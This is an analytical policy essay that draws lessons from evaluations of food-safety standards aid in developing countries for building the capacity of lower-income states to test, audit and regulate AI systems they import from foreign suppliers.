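# Building AI evaluation and oversight capacity in lower-income states: lessons from trade standards aid

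## What standards aid is and what overseeing AI requires

Governments in lower-income countries get most of their AI systems from foreign companies, and many have no way to check the sellers' claims. Suppose a health ministry is choosing software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, and the seller reports that the software misses few cases. To check this in its own clinics, the ministry would need local X-rays with diagnoses that doctors have confirmed, and staff who can run the software on them and interpret the results. It would also need a way to make the seller respond if the software missed more cases than reported. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 policy brief by Dias for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that computing power, suitable test data and trained people are hard to come by in much of the developing world, and that many public agencies there lack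 the means to do such checks themselves. The brief draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa.

Food exporters have long faced a similar problem, but as the ones being checked. A country that wants to sell fish or vegetables abroad has to show a foreign authority that they are safe, and it may lack the laboratory or staff to do so. For decades donors have provided standards aid, which is money, training and equipment to help developing countries meet food safety, animal and plant health, or product standards. Donors also had many of the projects assessed afterwards, which leaves a record of what kinds of checking capacity outside money can build. No published work seems to compare that record with AI oversight at any length, so any parallel between the two without a named source is an inference.

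### One food shipment

Consider a hypothetical shipment of green beans from a developing country to a richer one. The importing country limits how much of a certain pesticide may remain on the beans, in milligrams per kilogram. A laboratory in the exporting country tests a sample and reports the amount of residue. For the result to be comparable in both countries, the laboratory has to calibrate its instruments against shared reference measurements. This calibration is part of metrology, the science of measurement.

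The importing authority has never seen this laboratory, so an accreditation body examines the laboratory's staff, methods and equipment, and formally confirms that it is competent to do this particular test. An inspector then checks the consignment and its papers and issues a certificate. At the border, the importing authority can accept the certificate or test the beans again.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) calls the institutions in this chain quality infrastructure. It has four parts: setting standards, metrology, accreditation, and conformity assessment, which means checking by test, inspection or certification that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The parts are much less useful separately. An importer has little reason to trust results from a good laboratory that isn't accredited, and an accreditation body has no work in a country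 without laboratories.

The chain also needs many trained people. The World Bank counts fewer than 100 accredited auditors for the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in Ethiopia, a least developed country, compared with 12,000 in Germany. Poorer countries often save money by giving several of the jobs to one organisation. In 94 percent of low-income countries, the national standards body also does conformity assessment. The World Bank worries most about a body that certifies products and also decides which other certifiers are competent, because nobody can then count on its impartiality.

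### The two trade agreements

The beans fall under two agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body through which most governments agree on trade rules. The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) covers the limit on pesticide residue. SPS measures are rules that protect human, animal and plant life from risks such as contaminants, pests and disease. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) covers most other product requirements, such as how an exporter must pack and label the beans, and applies to both industrial and agricultural goods.

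Under both agreements, a government may choose how strongly to protect its people, as long as it does not discriminate arbitrarily between trading partners or restrict trade more than necessary. It must also base SPS measures on scientific evidence and a risk assessment. If it follows the international standard, which the Codex Alimentarius Commission sets for food, its measure is presumed lawful. A government that wants a stricter limit must justify it. Poor importing countries have the same rights as rich ones.

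Using these rights takes capacity. In the preamble to the SPS Agreement, WTO members recognise that developing countries may struggle to comply with importing countries' measures, and to draw up and apply measures in their own territories. Article 9, on technical assistance, mostly addresses the first difficulty. Members "agree to facilitate" assistance through advice, credits, donations and grants, including for expertise, training, equipment and new regulatory bodies. The stated purpose is to help developing countries reach the level of protection that applies "in their export markets". If an exporting country would have to invest heavily to meet an importing member's rules, that member "shall consider" helping. Article 9 sets no amount or deadline for either commitment.

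Article 11 of the TBT Agreement is somewhat broader. Members are to help one another, on request and on agreed terms, to set up standards bodies, regulators and conformity assessment bodies, and to meet foreign requirements. The article does not specify a sum of money either.

### The Standards and Trade Development Facility

At a WTO ministerial conference in Doha in November 2001, the heads of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization, the World Organisation for Animal Health, the World Bank and the WTO circulated a joint statement (WTO, *Participation of Developing Countries in the Development and Application of International Standards*, 2001). They committed to strengthening developing countries' capacity to establish and apply SPS measures, and agreed to explore new ways to coordinate and finance that work.

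The Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF), a partnership and trust fund, grew out of this statement. The STDF's *About us* describes a secretariat with offices in the WTO, a working group that decides on grants, and a policy committee above it. The World Bank and the WTO provided US$300,000 in 2003, a year before the facility's founding, and by 2010 contributions had reached US$4.3 million, according to the WTO's *Standards and Trade Development Facility* (2011).

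The STDF is still small. STDF (2026) reports 277 grants to date, worth US$85 million in all, or about US$300,000 each. More than 100 countries have benefited, and 60 percent of the resources have gone to least developed countries. Demand far exceeds supply. Countries submitted 380 applications in 2025, and the working group approved 14 grants that year.

Development banks and individual governments pay for standards aid through many other channels, so the STDF's budget is a poor guide to the size of the field. The facility is a useful source of evidence because it has paid outsiders to evaluate its work. It lists five external reviews of the whole programme and more than 35 independent evaluations of individual projects. One of the programme reviews, Project Economics Consulting's *External Evaluation of the Standards and Trade Development Facility* (2024), reports that the founders intended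 the facility to cover both SPS measures and technical barriers to trade, but that it has worked mainly on SPS capacity from the start. The STDF therefore offers much more evidence on food, plants and animals than on manufactured goods.

### Testing, auditing and regulating AI

Overseeing an imported AI system consists of testing, auditing and regulating it. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model or system does, such as its error rate on a set of questions. The model is the trained core, and the system is the whole product that people use, including the supplier's instructions to the model, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the screens. A buyer needs to know which of these was tested. Dias points out that most evaluations are of models, so they miss problems that arise when somebody retrains the model for a special purpose or builds a product around it. Dias argues that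 developing countries particularly need tests of whole systems because applications there are often built on open models from elsewhere.

An audit is an independent, documented examination of the data, behaviour or effects of one particular system in or near use. An evaluation of the X-ray software would measure its error rate on a fixed set of images. An auditor might also visit the clinics to check whether the software works on images from their older machines, whether staff overrule it when they should, and whether the patients it misses have something in common. The auditor would need access to sites and records, and someone must have the authority to grant it.

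Regulating means setting requirements and making people meet them, which a state can do by law. In the EU's AI Act, legislators specified what developers and deployers must assess, how they must assess it and who may do the assessments. Dias describes a bill in Brazil, an upper-middle-income country, that would require risk and impact assessments and let regulators accredit professional assessors. But most developing countries have not adopted AI-specific rules that make testing compulsory.

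A ministry can also regulate through procurement by writing a test and a right of audit into the contract, which may not require a new law. Article 1.4 of the WTO's TBT Agreement excludes the specifications that public bodies write for their own purchases, leaving them to a separate agreement on government procurement where that agreement applies. But a purchasing contract covers only what the ministry buys, such as the X-ray software, and not a private lender's credit scoring or a chatbot that people use on their own phones.

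Set beside the beans, the parts line up roughly like this:

| The beans | The X-ray software |
| --- | --- |
| A legal limit on pesticide residue | A law or contract term, such as a maximum share of missed cases |
| A laboratory test on a sample | An AI evaluation on a sample of local X-rays |
| Shared reference measurements | Agreed test data and scoring methods |
| Accreditation of the laboratory | Accreditation of the testers and auditors |
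| Inspection and a certificate | An audit in the clinics, with written findings |

The bottom row is the loosest fit, since an inspector sees a consignment once and an auditor studies a system at work.

Capacity to oversee AI is different from capacity to build it. A country could have data centres and a software industry but nobody whose job is to test the AI its health ministry buys. It could also test AI competently without ever training a model, much as a food laboratory can measure residues without growing beans. Computing power, local data and people who understand machine learning serve both purposes, but spending on building AI does not automatically produce the capacity to oversee it. The UN's planned Global Fund for AI, for example, is meant to bring every country up to a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, and Dias has to argue separately that checking AI should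 be a core part of it.

A national AI strategy does not give a state oversight capacity either. Dias classes such strategies with ethics guidelines as non-binding norms, which rely on voluntary compliance and need more specific steps to take effect. Oversight capacity depends on whether particular people can run a test or an audit, and whether anyone has to act on the result.

### Where food and AI differ

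Standards aid has mostly served exporters. When a country exports beans, the residue limit protects people elsewhere. With AI, the lower-income state is the importer, and the people at risk are its own. The export purpose appears in Article 9 of the SPS Agreement and carried over into practice. In 2009 the home page of the Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF) described better health in local markets as a possible benefit "in addition to" easier trade. Fifteen years later, Project Economics Consulting noted that effects on domestic markets would be indirect and that projects do not measure them.

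The WTO's *Standards and Trade Development Facility* describes the facility as helping imports as well as exports to meet SPS requirements. Knut Berdal, an official at Norway's agriculture ministry, says in the facility's annual report that work on export capacities also improves "the national import control capacities". This is plausible, since a laboratory that can test outgoing beans can test incoming ones. But it is a donor's remark in a document that makes the case for more funding, and if projects do not measure domestic effects, they cannot show how often this happens. The export motive affects who pays for testing and who insists on it, as well as what is tested.

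Standards aid and AI oversight also differ in what they have to measure. Chemists have an agreed way of measuring a pesticide residue, and two competent laboratories testing the same sample should get nearly the same answer. Governments argue about how much residue to allow in food, but they agree on the unit. Some properties of AI are nearly as easy to measure. For example, if doctors have confirmed the diagnoses, evaluators can find the share of tuberculosis cases that an AI tool misses by counting them.

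Many harms are not like that. Dias cites a widely used test of bias in question-answering that covers age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation, but not caste. Testers in India, a lower-middle-income country, had to rework it heavily or write their own. Even where the categories are settled, the right measure depends on the use. An auditor checking for bias may focus on whether a lending system approves the people it should, but on whether a health care system misses people who are ill. An error rate tolerable in a customer service chatbot could be unacceptable in a clinic.

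International standards for AI are still incomplete. Indermit Gill, the chief economist of the World Bank, contrasts an abundance of standards for products like packaged potato chips with "huge gaps" for artificial intelligence. So a state that wants to test imported AI has to decide what counts as harm and how to score it, decisions a food laboratory usually doesn't have to make.

The last difference is that software changes after it has been tested. The beans that an inspector certifies are the ones that arrive, but an AI supplier that runs its model on its own servers can replace it overnight without changing the interface. The test result then describes a product that is no longer in use. Article 5.2.7 of the WTO's TBT Agreement addresses a similar problem. When a product's specifications change after approval, it limits the new assessment to what is necessary to decide whether there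 is still adequate confidence in the product. But such a rule is only useful to an authority that knows about the change, and the buyer of a hosted AI system may not know that the model has been replaced.

Software is easier to test than food in one respect, because all copies of a given version are the same. Each consignment of beans may need a new sample, but part of a program's test in one country could be useful in another. Each country would still have to do some testing of its own, because patients, languages and X-ray machines differ. The ministry would also have to know which version it has, so the supplier would have to agree in the contract to give notice of changes and allow a new test after each one.

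## What evaluations of standards aid found

For *Beyond Results* (2018), Jens Andersson, a consultant to the STDF, read the independent evaluations of its finished projects and rated the projects on a common scale. A meta-evaluation like this can be no better than the reports it draws on, but unlike an evaluation of a single project, it can compare different kinds of project.

### How 22 projects scored

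By the end of September 2017 the STDF had completed 61 projects, and external evaluators had assessed 25 of them. The chair of the STDF's working group normally picks projects for evaluation at random, so the sample should not favour those that donors are proud of. Andersson rated 22 reports, one of which covered two linked projects in West Africa. He left out a Ugandan report that the STDF had not commissioned and that did not follow the usual criteria, and a Tanzanian report that the STDF had not approved. The STDF may have withheld approval because the report was poor or because its findings were unwelcome, but Andersson does not give the reason.

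He used five criteria that aid donors commonly apply, and graded each project "Very good", "Good", "Poor" or "Not addressed" on each of them.

| Criterion | What it asks | Projects rated "Good" or "Very good" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | Did the project fit people's needs and the STDF's aims? | 18 of 22 |
| Effectiveness | Did it achieve its stated objectives? | 22 of 22 |
| Efficiency | Did it run to time and budget? | 18 of 22 |
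| Impact | Did it contribute to market access, better health protection or less poverty? | 7 of 22 |
| Sustainability | Are the benefits likely to continue? | Slightly better than impact, with two "Very good" |

The share of "Very good" ratings falls from each row to the next. The perfect result for effectiveness is less impressive than it looks, because a project could miss one or more significant outputs and still get "Good". An output is what a project delivers, such as a course, and an outcome is a resulting change in what people or institutions do. Evaluators had little trouble checking outputs, but eight of the 22 reports contain no clear sign of any outcome. At one workshop, for example, officials from Asia-Pacific countries learned a structured method for assessing gaps in their food control systems. The workshop met its aims, but the evaluator found it less successful in getting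 them to apply the method at home.

For the other 15 projects, impact was either unsatisfactory or not assessed, so they cannot all be counted as failures. Evaluators did not properly assess sustainability in seven cases, and in the rest they mostly forecast it. A typical "Good" rating went to a project in Paraguay and Sri Lanka whose evaluator saw "potential for sustainability over the long term" but worried about who would maintain its web-based infrastructure. Andersson's overall impression is that some projects leave a legacy, and that longer-term results depend on further support or on changes in the country itself.

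### Why isolated training did least

Andersson sorted the projects into three types. Nine were technical assistance, meaning workshops, courses, studies and assessment tools. Four were institution building, which tries to reform or strengthen public administrations and involve the private sector. The remaining nine were sector development, which works on one product or industry with everyone from farmers to officials and usually includes some training and institution building.

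The three types of project scored about the same on relevance, effectiveness and efficiency, but differed on impact and sustainability. On those two criteria, sector development scored much higher than the others, institution building came in the middle, and technical assistance averaged below one on a scale from zero to three. No technical assistance project scored above "Poor" for impact.

The main explanation is that a course produces the result donors want only if several other things also happen. Suppose an agency sends two officials to learn risk assessment. For exports to benefit, the officials have to learn the method, stay in their jobs, and have the equipment and authority to use it. Exporters then have to change what they do, and the importing country has to notice. Project evaluations found that staff turnover was a problem in Rwanda and Uganda, both low-income countries, and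 that Uganda also had too few facilities for identifying plant pests. One evaluator wrote that "lack of knowledge is not necessarily the bottleneck in meeting international standards" and recommended working on institutions and infrastructure instead. A short course on AI testing would presumably face the same difficulty in a ministry that has no test data and no right to inspect the systems it buys.

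Part of the gap may come from the scoring, though. "Poor" counts as one point on Andersson's scale, so "Not addressed" presumably counts as zero. A course whose evaluator never looked for impact would then lower the average more than a course rated "Poor" for impact. After a risk-assessment course in India, for instance, the evaluator noted that a later survey could have asked participants what they had done with their training. Three of the technical assistance projects did get "Good" for sustainability. In one of them, on animal health, the evaluator found that the participants and their institutions were still benefiting after the training ended.

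The better sector projects had concrete results. In Thailand and Viet Nam, both middle-income countries, one project trained people in the fruit and vegetable trade to manage food safety. The evaluator reported that all the beneficiaries visited had gained through better market access, higher incomes and fewer rejected products, even though 47 percent of the project's deliverables arrived seven to twelve months late. In Costa Rica, an upper-middle-income country at the time, a project set up a system for tracing cattle movements. Local developers built the software, and the system also helped against cattle theft, which farmers already cared about.

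But projects that worked on a whole sector did not always succeed. Another project in Viet Nam improved the quality of small farmers' vegetables but did less for their incomes. It promoted cherry tomatoes and baby cucumbers, which were new to the farmers and whose sale depended on a single processing company. There was also a risk that shoppers could not tell the safer vegetables from ordinary ones and so would have no reason to pay more.

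Sector projects also had more money. Andersson names six projects as particularly successful. All six were sector development projects, with total budgets of about US$640,000 to US$765,000 each. The course in India cost about US$110,000 and the Asia-Pacific workshop about US$177,000. His averages do not separate the effect of a project's design from that of its budget. Money alone may not explain the difference, since Project Economics Consulting later found little correlation between the size of an STDF grant and its apparent effects on trade. The consultants had the impression, from anecdotal evidence, that co-financing mattered more, because governments gave more political support to projects that they or several donors had helped to pay for.

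Institution building is probably the most relevant type for AI oversight, but it has the least evidence. Only four of its projects were rated, so changing one rating by one grade shifts the average by a quarter of a point on a three-point scale. Its middle position could easily be due to which projects happened to be sampled.

The reports are more useful on what hinders institutional change. In Rwanda, a horticulture project produced recommendations that only the government and legislature could carry out, and its evaluator warned that this can take a very long time. In Cambodia, national authorities gave an action plan weak backing, and a larger donor's project then displaced it. Of the 126 lessons the evaluators drew, 70 percent concerned something they thought was missing. The most common lesson was the need for follow-up. Andersson adds that governments and other donors rarely continue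 the work on their own initiative.

### The 2019 review

Nathan Associates' *External Evaluation of the Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF)* (2019), one of the reviews of the whole programme, covers the years 2014 to 2018. The consultants held more than 100 interviews and spent a week each in Uganda and in Guatemala, an upper-middle-income country. They also sent a survey to over 289 people but received only 30 answers, and warned that the results had limited validity.

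Evaluations of standards aid found gains in market access. People in Uganda reported that foreign authorities were intercepting and rejecting far fewer shipments in the sectors where the STDF had worked, such as flowers for the EU and maize, fish and dairy products for Kenya. In Guatemala, officials said that new veterinary legislation was helping them in trade negotiations with Mexico. Nathan Associates attribute the Ugandan improvement directly to several STDF projects, which seems too confident, because rejections can also fall when an importer inspects less often or exporters make changes for their own reasons.

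The consultants, Nathan Associates, concluded that the STDF's overall effect on developing countries was small because it could pay for only a limited number of projects. In its annual report for 2017, the STDF had credited ten of 49 grants with improving market access, although many of the others were too recent to have shown results.

There was little follow-up once a project ended. The STDF did some monitoring, but mostly to gather results rather than to help the new capacity survive. Its survival depended largely on the commitment and means of the local organisation that had run the project. In Uganda, the STDF's founding partners, such as the World Bank and the Food and Agriculture Organization, were well placed to help. Their country officers said they would like to be involved, but they knew nothing about the STDF's past projects there.

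The 2019 review by Nathan Associates also found weak impact and sustainability, but this finding is only partly independent of Andersson's. The review cites his ratings, and its own evidence comes mainly from interviews and the two country visits.

### The 2024 review

Project Economics Consulting had more data. For the period from 2020, the team interviewed about 130 people, ran five surveys and visited Thailand, Guatemala, El Salvador, Mozambique and South Africa. It also examined international trade statistics and used contribution analysis to connect them to the STDF. In contribution analysis, evaluators set out the steps by which a project should lead to a result and look for evidence that the project played a meaningful part. Because the method does not require a comparison group, it cannot establish how much of a change would have happened anyway.

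The team had few project evaluations to draw on. The STDF had completed 19 projects in the period, but outsiders had evaluated only one of them afterwards, partly because the pandemic had stopped travel. The review therefore included three case studies of its own.

Between 2019 and 2022, exports of plants, animals and food grew by 26 percent in least developed countries with STDF grants, compared with 23 percent in least developed countries generally. In the three case studies, exports of the targeted goods also grew faster than the countries' total exports.

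Project Economics Consulting acknowledges that this does not prove causation, but argues that a three-point lead is a significant contribution for such a small facility. The facility's small size is better seen as a reason for doubt. The STDF provides less than 1 percent of all aid for SPS capacity, so it seems unlikely to have moved the food exports of a whole group of countries by three percentage points. Countries with growing food exports also have more reason to apply for an STDF grant. And the figures measure the value of exports in a period when world food prices rose steeply, so they depend on which foods each country sold.

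One of the case studies shows how little can be learned from comparing export growth in targeted goods with growth in all goods. An STDF project in Southeast Asia introduced software for reporting plant pests, and exports of the targeted goods grew by 36 percent, while exports of all goods grew by 19 percent. But officials used the software less and less after the project ended, so its continued use probably did not cause the growth in those exports.

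The review is also inconsistent on whether results last. STDF members surveyed rated the sustainability of results 8.36 out of 10, but the evaluators saw use of the new capacity decline in two of the three case studies, the pest software and a group of Central American laboratories. Beneficiaries of the laboratory project and of the third project, on fruit flies in southern Africa, had some concerns about whether the capacity would last.

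The case studies are more trustworthy than the score for at least two reasons. Members of the partnership help fund and run the STDF, and few survey respondents came from least developed countries, so most respondents could not see whether a particular laboratory was still working. It is also unclear what they were scoring, because the STDF's documents use "sustainability" for economic, social and environmental goals as well as for capacity that lasts. A member could have given the facility a high score for its attention to climate change without having any view about laboratories.

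Some gains from standards aid have lasted. ePhyto, a system for exchanging plant health certificates electronically instead of on paper, was the only project that had a full evaluation. The evaluators found that it saved time and money, reduced fraud, and built capacity that looked durable in many developing countries. By the end of 2025, 96 countries were exchanging certificates this way, according to World Trade Scanner's *STDF Expands SPS Innovations to Boost Safe Trade and Food Security*. Exporters need a plant health certificate whether or not a donor is involved, which may be why ePhyto kept its users and the pest software lost them. The same article reports that all 16 members of the Southern African Development Community adopted common guidelines for registering biopesticides after a regional project.

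### Exporters in Senegal

None of these studies compares people who received help with similar people who did not, but a study of another funder's programme does. The EU-financed Pesticides Initiative Program helped fruit and vegetable exporters in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific to meet European rules on pesticides. Jaud and Cadot (2012), in *A Second Look at the Pesticides Initiative Program*, examined the programme's effect on firms in Senegal, a lower-middle-income country. Their data cover 2000 to 2008 and include each firm's sales, employment, exports by product and destination, and year of enrolment.

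Jaud and Cadot used a method called difference-in-differences. If exports by enrolled firms rise by 30 percent and exports by other firms rise by 20 percent, the estimated effect of the programme is ten percentage points. A good harvest or a rise in prices that helps all firms equally does not affect the estimate. To make the comparison fairer, they also ran a version that matched enrolled firms with similar firms that had not enrolled.

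The evaluation found no significant effect on exports when all products and destinations were pooled, but a positive effect on exports of fresh fruit and vegetables to the EU. This pattern is plausible because the programme dealt with European pesticide rules. The effect on firms' total exports is less clear. Firms may have shifted some sales to Europe from other markets, or the pooled data may have been too noisy to show a modest gain. The method also does not account for firms choosing whether to enrol, and those that did may have been planning to expand in Europe anyway.

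The Senegal result fits Andersson's ratings fairly well. Both suggest that standards aid can work when it concentrates on particular products and a market that people want to sell to. But exports are a poor measure of what a state can do. A firm can start selling more beans to Europe because it has changed how it sprays them or pays a private laboratory abroad, while the public inspectors at home are no more capable than before. A government that wants to check imported AI needs capable inspectors, and Jaud and Cadot did not study whether the aid improved them.

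### How far the evidence can be trusted

Andersson acknowledges that his ratings are subjective. He was interpreting reports that were themselves one person's interpretation of a project, usually written with little time and money. He considered most of them good for small evaluations of complex projects. Eight of the 22 had a poor discussion of their methods and limitations, or none. In seven, the conclusions did not follow clearly from the findings. He suggests that it is hard to find one person who knows both food safety and evaluation methods, and that the STDF should reconsider the balance between the two.

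Many evaluators also had no baselines or targets to measure results against. The STDF did not ask applicants for a logical framework, a table of intended results and indicators, until 2009, and some early projects had none. In 2024, Project Economics Consulting was still recommending that the facility set a baseline and a target for each of its programme-wide indicators. Without a baseline, an evaluator who finds a competent laboratory cannot be sure it was any worse before the project. A donor to AI oversight could easily avoid this problem by recording at the start how many AI systems a regulator has tested, and whether any supplier had to change something as a result.

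The timing of an evaluation is harder to get right. On average the report came out slightly more than two years after the project ended, but the gap ranged from one month to more than five years. In six of the eight cases where it exceeded two and a half years, the evaluators complained that people had moved on and memories had faded. Andersson therefore recommends a limit of two years. But two years may be too short to find out whether a capacity lasts, especially if the equipment is still fairly new. A single visit will always be a compromise, because evaluators learn more about what the project did if they go early and more about what remains if they go late.

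The countries are not a random sample, even if the projects within the STDF's portfolio were. The facility responds to applications, so a country needs an organisation that can write one, and since 2008 applicants have also had to show support from governments or other organisations in the country. One of the early evaluators advised choosing countries that had no violent conflict, were of manageable size and were sincerely committed. This is a sensible way to spend money well, but it means the record probably overstates what the same aid would do in states with weaker governments. All the projects in Andersson's study had ended by 2015, so they cannot show whether the STDF's later changes to its procedures made a difference.

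The STDF commissioned Andersson's study, and the WTO commissioned the two programme reviews on the STDF's behalf. In 2024 a six-person steering group from the STDF's working group oversaw the evaluators, and working group members and the secretariat sent 120 comments on the draft. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, describes the review as "undertaken in close consultation with donors". Project Economics Consulting says its team worked without interference, and the unflattering passages on declining use make this believable. But the evaluators developed their recommendations with the people they were evaluating, which may have softened the tone.

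The distortion is clearer in how the STDF reports the findings. Its page about the evaluations quotes the 2024 review's statement that the facility has delivered "significant and tangible results", but does not mention the case studies in which use declined. In *20 years of safe trade for sustainable development* (2024), the STDF goes further and says that evaluations show "a significant return on investment". Andersson had found that none of the reports he rated could provide comparative evidence of value for money. Nathan Associates did call the secretariat "excellent value for money", but based this on the amount and quality of six staff members' work and on interviewees' opinions. Neither is a return on investment in the usual sense, which compares benefits with costs.

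Some of this may improve. In its *Monitoring, Evaluation and Learning Framework* (2026), the STDF promises more evaluations after projects end, and studies at the start and finish of projects "where possible". It still aims to give a credible account of its contribution rather than to isolate cause and effect. This is reasonable for a facility with many small grants, since a rigorous trial could cost more than the project it examined.

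One of Andersson's recommendations, however, could make the record less reliable. He suggests that the STDF concentrate its later evaluations on projects expected to have had lasting results, and perhaps give priority to sector development. That would save money on visits to long-finished workshops. But the STDF would also be choosing likely successes instead of selecting projects at random, so average scores would rise even if the projects were no better.

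## Who has a reason to demand testing

The Senegalese exporters in Jaud and Cadot's study had reason to care about pesticide rules because they wanted to sell in Europe. Much food testing in lower-income countries starts when a foreign buyer or border authority rejects a shipment, the exporter loses money, and exporters press for a laboratory whose results foreign buyers and authorities will accept.

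### The ban on Ugandan fish

This pressure was especially strong in Uganda, a low-income country that exports Nile perch from Lake Victoria. *Bans, Tests and Alchemy* (Ponte 2005) puts these exports at just over US$1 million in 1990 and more than US$45 million in 1996. Three import bans followed. In February 1997 Spain and Italy stopped buying the fish after reporting salmonella and other bacteria. From that December until the following June, the EU banned fresh fish from the region because of a cholera outbreak. The World Health Organization's evidence that the fish posed no risk came too late to prevent the damage.

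The third ban lasted the longest. Ugandan newspapers had reported that some fishermen were using poison to catch fish. In March 1999 the Uganda National Bureau of Standards told the EU that it could not guarantee the safety of exports, and in April the EU banned fish from Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania.

*Uganda Country Report on the Integration of Multiple Sources of Technical Assistance* (Zaramba 2002) gives the government's account of the losses. Fish earned Uganda US$17 million in the first three months of 1999 and US$2.5 million in the next four, so average monthly earnings fell by almost 90 percent. Three of the 11 fish factories closed and the others ran at a fifth of capacity. About 32,000 of the 100,000 people who made a living from fishing lost their work.

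EU inspectors wanted proof that the fish contained no pesticide, and no laboratory in Uganda could provide it. The Government Chemist's laboratory had received US$160,000 worth of facilities, but the inspectors still considered its capacity totally inadequate. The fish industry turned to a Belgian company, Chemiphar, which opened a private laboratory in Kampala with support from the UN's industrial development agency. According to the magazine Down To Earth, about seven months into the ban one processor expected to submit its first samples for pesticide testing within a week. The government also put a single department in charge of fish safety and gave its inspectors written procedures. The EU lifted the ban in mid-2000.

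The World Bank reports that aid agencies tried to upgrade the industry before the bans and largely failed. It also reports that exports rose from US$39 million before the ban to US$88 million in 2002. Estimates of the earlier figure go as high as US$60 million, so the growth may have been smaller, and a shortage of fish in Europe also pushed up prices. Even so, the factories had a clear reason to pay for better controls. Ponte estimates that the extra procedures, including product tests, cost the whole industry about US$540,000 a year, less than 1 percent of its export receipts.

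The ban created a demand for test results that the EU would accept, rather than for safe fish. Ponte points out that the EU never proved the fish unsafe and justified its bans by the poor state of Uganda's controls. EU inspectors stopped visiting after 2000, and one well-placed informant told Ponte that quality assurance was slowly deteriorating as a result. Some processors tested for pesticides only once or twice a month instead of for every consignment, and at least one company changed laboratories because its results were "too bad".

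Officials also had reason to become less open. The Bureau of Standards had admitted a problem, and a ban of more than a year followed. By the time of Ponte's research, the authorities were closing factories where they found faults and letting them fix the faults without publicity. A regulator that finds a fault in an AI system could also be tempted to keep it quiet if publishing it might drive away a supplier or a donor.

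This kind of demand also depends on the trade surviving. Daily Monitor's *Nile Perch Decline Threatens Uganda's Fish Factories with Collapse* (2026) reports that overfishing has reduced the number of factories from 26 in 2012 to fewer than six. That leaves far fewer exporters to pay for tests.

### Whether people at home became safer

Zaramba, a director at Uganda's health ministry, praised the country's "world-class food control system for fish exports". The same document describes food control in general as "severely hampered" by an obsolete law and a lack of staff and laboratories. Three years later, Ponte found that Uganda still had no standards or operating procedures for fish sold locally or to neighbouring countries, although fish supplied more than half of the protein Ugandans ate.

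Evidence from other countries is thin. Only three of the 22 project evaluations that Andersson rated explicitly mention spillovers, meaning side effects beyond the project's own aims. In West Africa, training on fruit flies connected people in the fruit trade. In Mali, a low-income country, a mango project indirectly helped to develop quality standards for other products and to clarify the roles of government and private firms. In Brazil, a project on aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, spread its research results more widely than planned. None of these findings is a measure of whether food sold domestically became safer.

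The STDF later paid two researchers at Michigan State University, Bourquin and Thiagarajan, to look for such effects. For *Spillover Effects of Export-Oriented SPS Technical Assistance on the Domestic Food Safety* (2018), they worked with a group of specialists who listed 18 possible benefits and five possible harms. They then searched project reports and found mentions of 17 of the benefits but very little about the harms. They suspected that people who write project reports are reluctant to mention bad outcomes. Most of the evidence was anecdotal, and they found no published study that had set out to measure spillovers.

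In 2014 Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, banned domestic use of the pesticide dimethoate to protect its exports to the EU, which may also have made local vegetables safer. Better facilities help only if people use them. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, growers and exporters made little use of new mango-packing facilities, partly because they did not want to pay the fees.

The main worry is that export controls create two separate systems, with safe food going abroad and the rest staying at home. Exporters who test for pesticides before shipping sometimes sell the rejected produce locally. Bourquin and Thiagarajan knew of no research establishing how often this happens, or whether the rejected produce is any worse than what local shoppers would otherwise buy. Uganda had two sets of rules, but that doesn't prove the export rules made local fish more dangerous.

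STDF's *Bridging the benefits* reports a more hopeful finding from a World Bank Group study of 34 African countries. Those with more capable veterinary services had less disease from meat, milk and other animal foods, and nearly all the countries with less disease had exported animals or animal products for a long time. Exports may have paid for better controls that also protected people at home. Countries with competent governments may equally have been better at both exporting and controlling disease, and the correlation cannot show which explanation is right.

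Bourquin and Thiagarajan expected more spillovers where people at home eat the exported product and the regulator has enough money, and fewer where donors are responding to a crisis. These are hypotheses, but they fit Uganda fairly well. Ugandans ate a lot of fish, but the regulator was short of money and the aid came in an emergency.

### Why imported AI lacks this pressure

If X-ray software misses tuberculosis cases in a district clinic, the patients suffer, but the supplier still gets its fee. The ministry that chose the software may not want to find out, and the patients may never learn that software read their X-rays. Nobody involved loses money every week until someone produces an acceptable test, as the Ugandan factory owners did.

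The importing state could in principle refuse the product, as the EU did. But the EU had leverage because chilled perch, which went mostly to Europe, had made up 70 to 75 percent of Uganda's fish exports by volume. A small low-income country accounts for very little of a large AI company's sales, and it may need the software more than the company needs the contract. Larger developing countries have more leverage. Dias cites figures that rank India and Brazil second and third in ChatGPT use, with 16 and 5.8 percent of visitors.

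Some AI companies in developing countries do face export pressure. One practitioner Dias interviewed said that mainly firms with international clients have their systems assessed, because of foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. As with the green beans, these assessments protect foreign customers and not people at home.

### Missing money or missing capacity

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, a July paper from the Eticas Foundation, that the shortage of testing is "not, at root, a capacity problem but a funding problem". They counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They think auditors would appear if somebody required audits and paid for them.

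The main evidence comes from Eticas's own work. Every Eticas project in these regions happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN body chose to pay for it, not because a law required it. With the German development agency GIZ, Eticas assessed 13 systems in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia-Pacific between 2022 and 2026, using small teams and modest budgets. The developers willingly shared code, data and models. But a developer that fixed every problem got no certificate, no advantage in bidding for contracts and no easier access to funding.

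Galdon Clavell and Magaard also draw on other fields. In 2005 medical journal editors began to require researchers to register their trials as a condition of publication, and registrations at ClinicalTrials.gov tripled within two years. In the 1930s, American securities law created the modern financial audit industry. The first example is rather weak support, because researchers who run clinical trials already have the skills to register them. The second is a closer parallel because it involved a new profession, though in a rich country.

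Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. They disclose both facts. A rule that required independent evaluation as a condition of funding would bring firms like theirs more work. The argument could still be right, but it needs support from people with less to gain.

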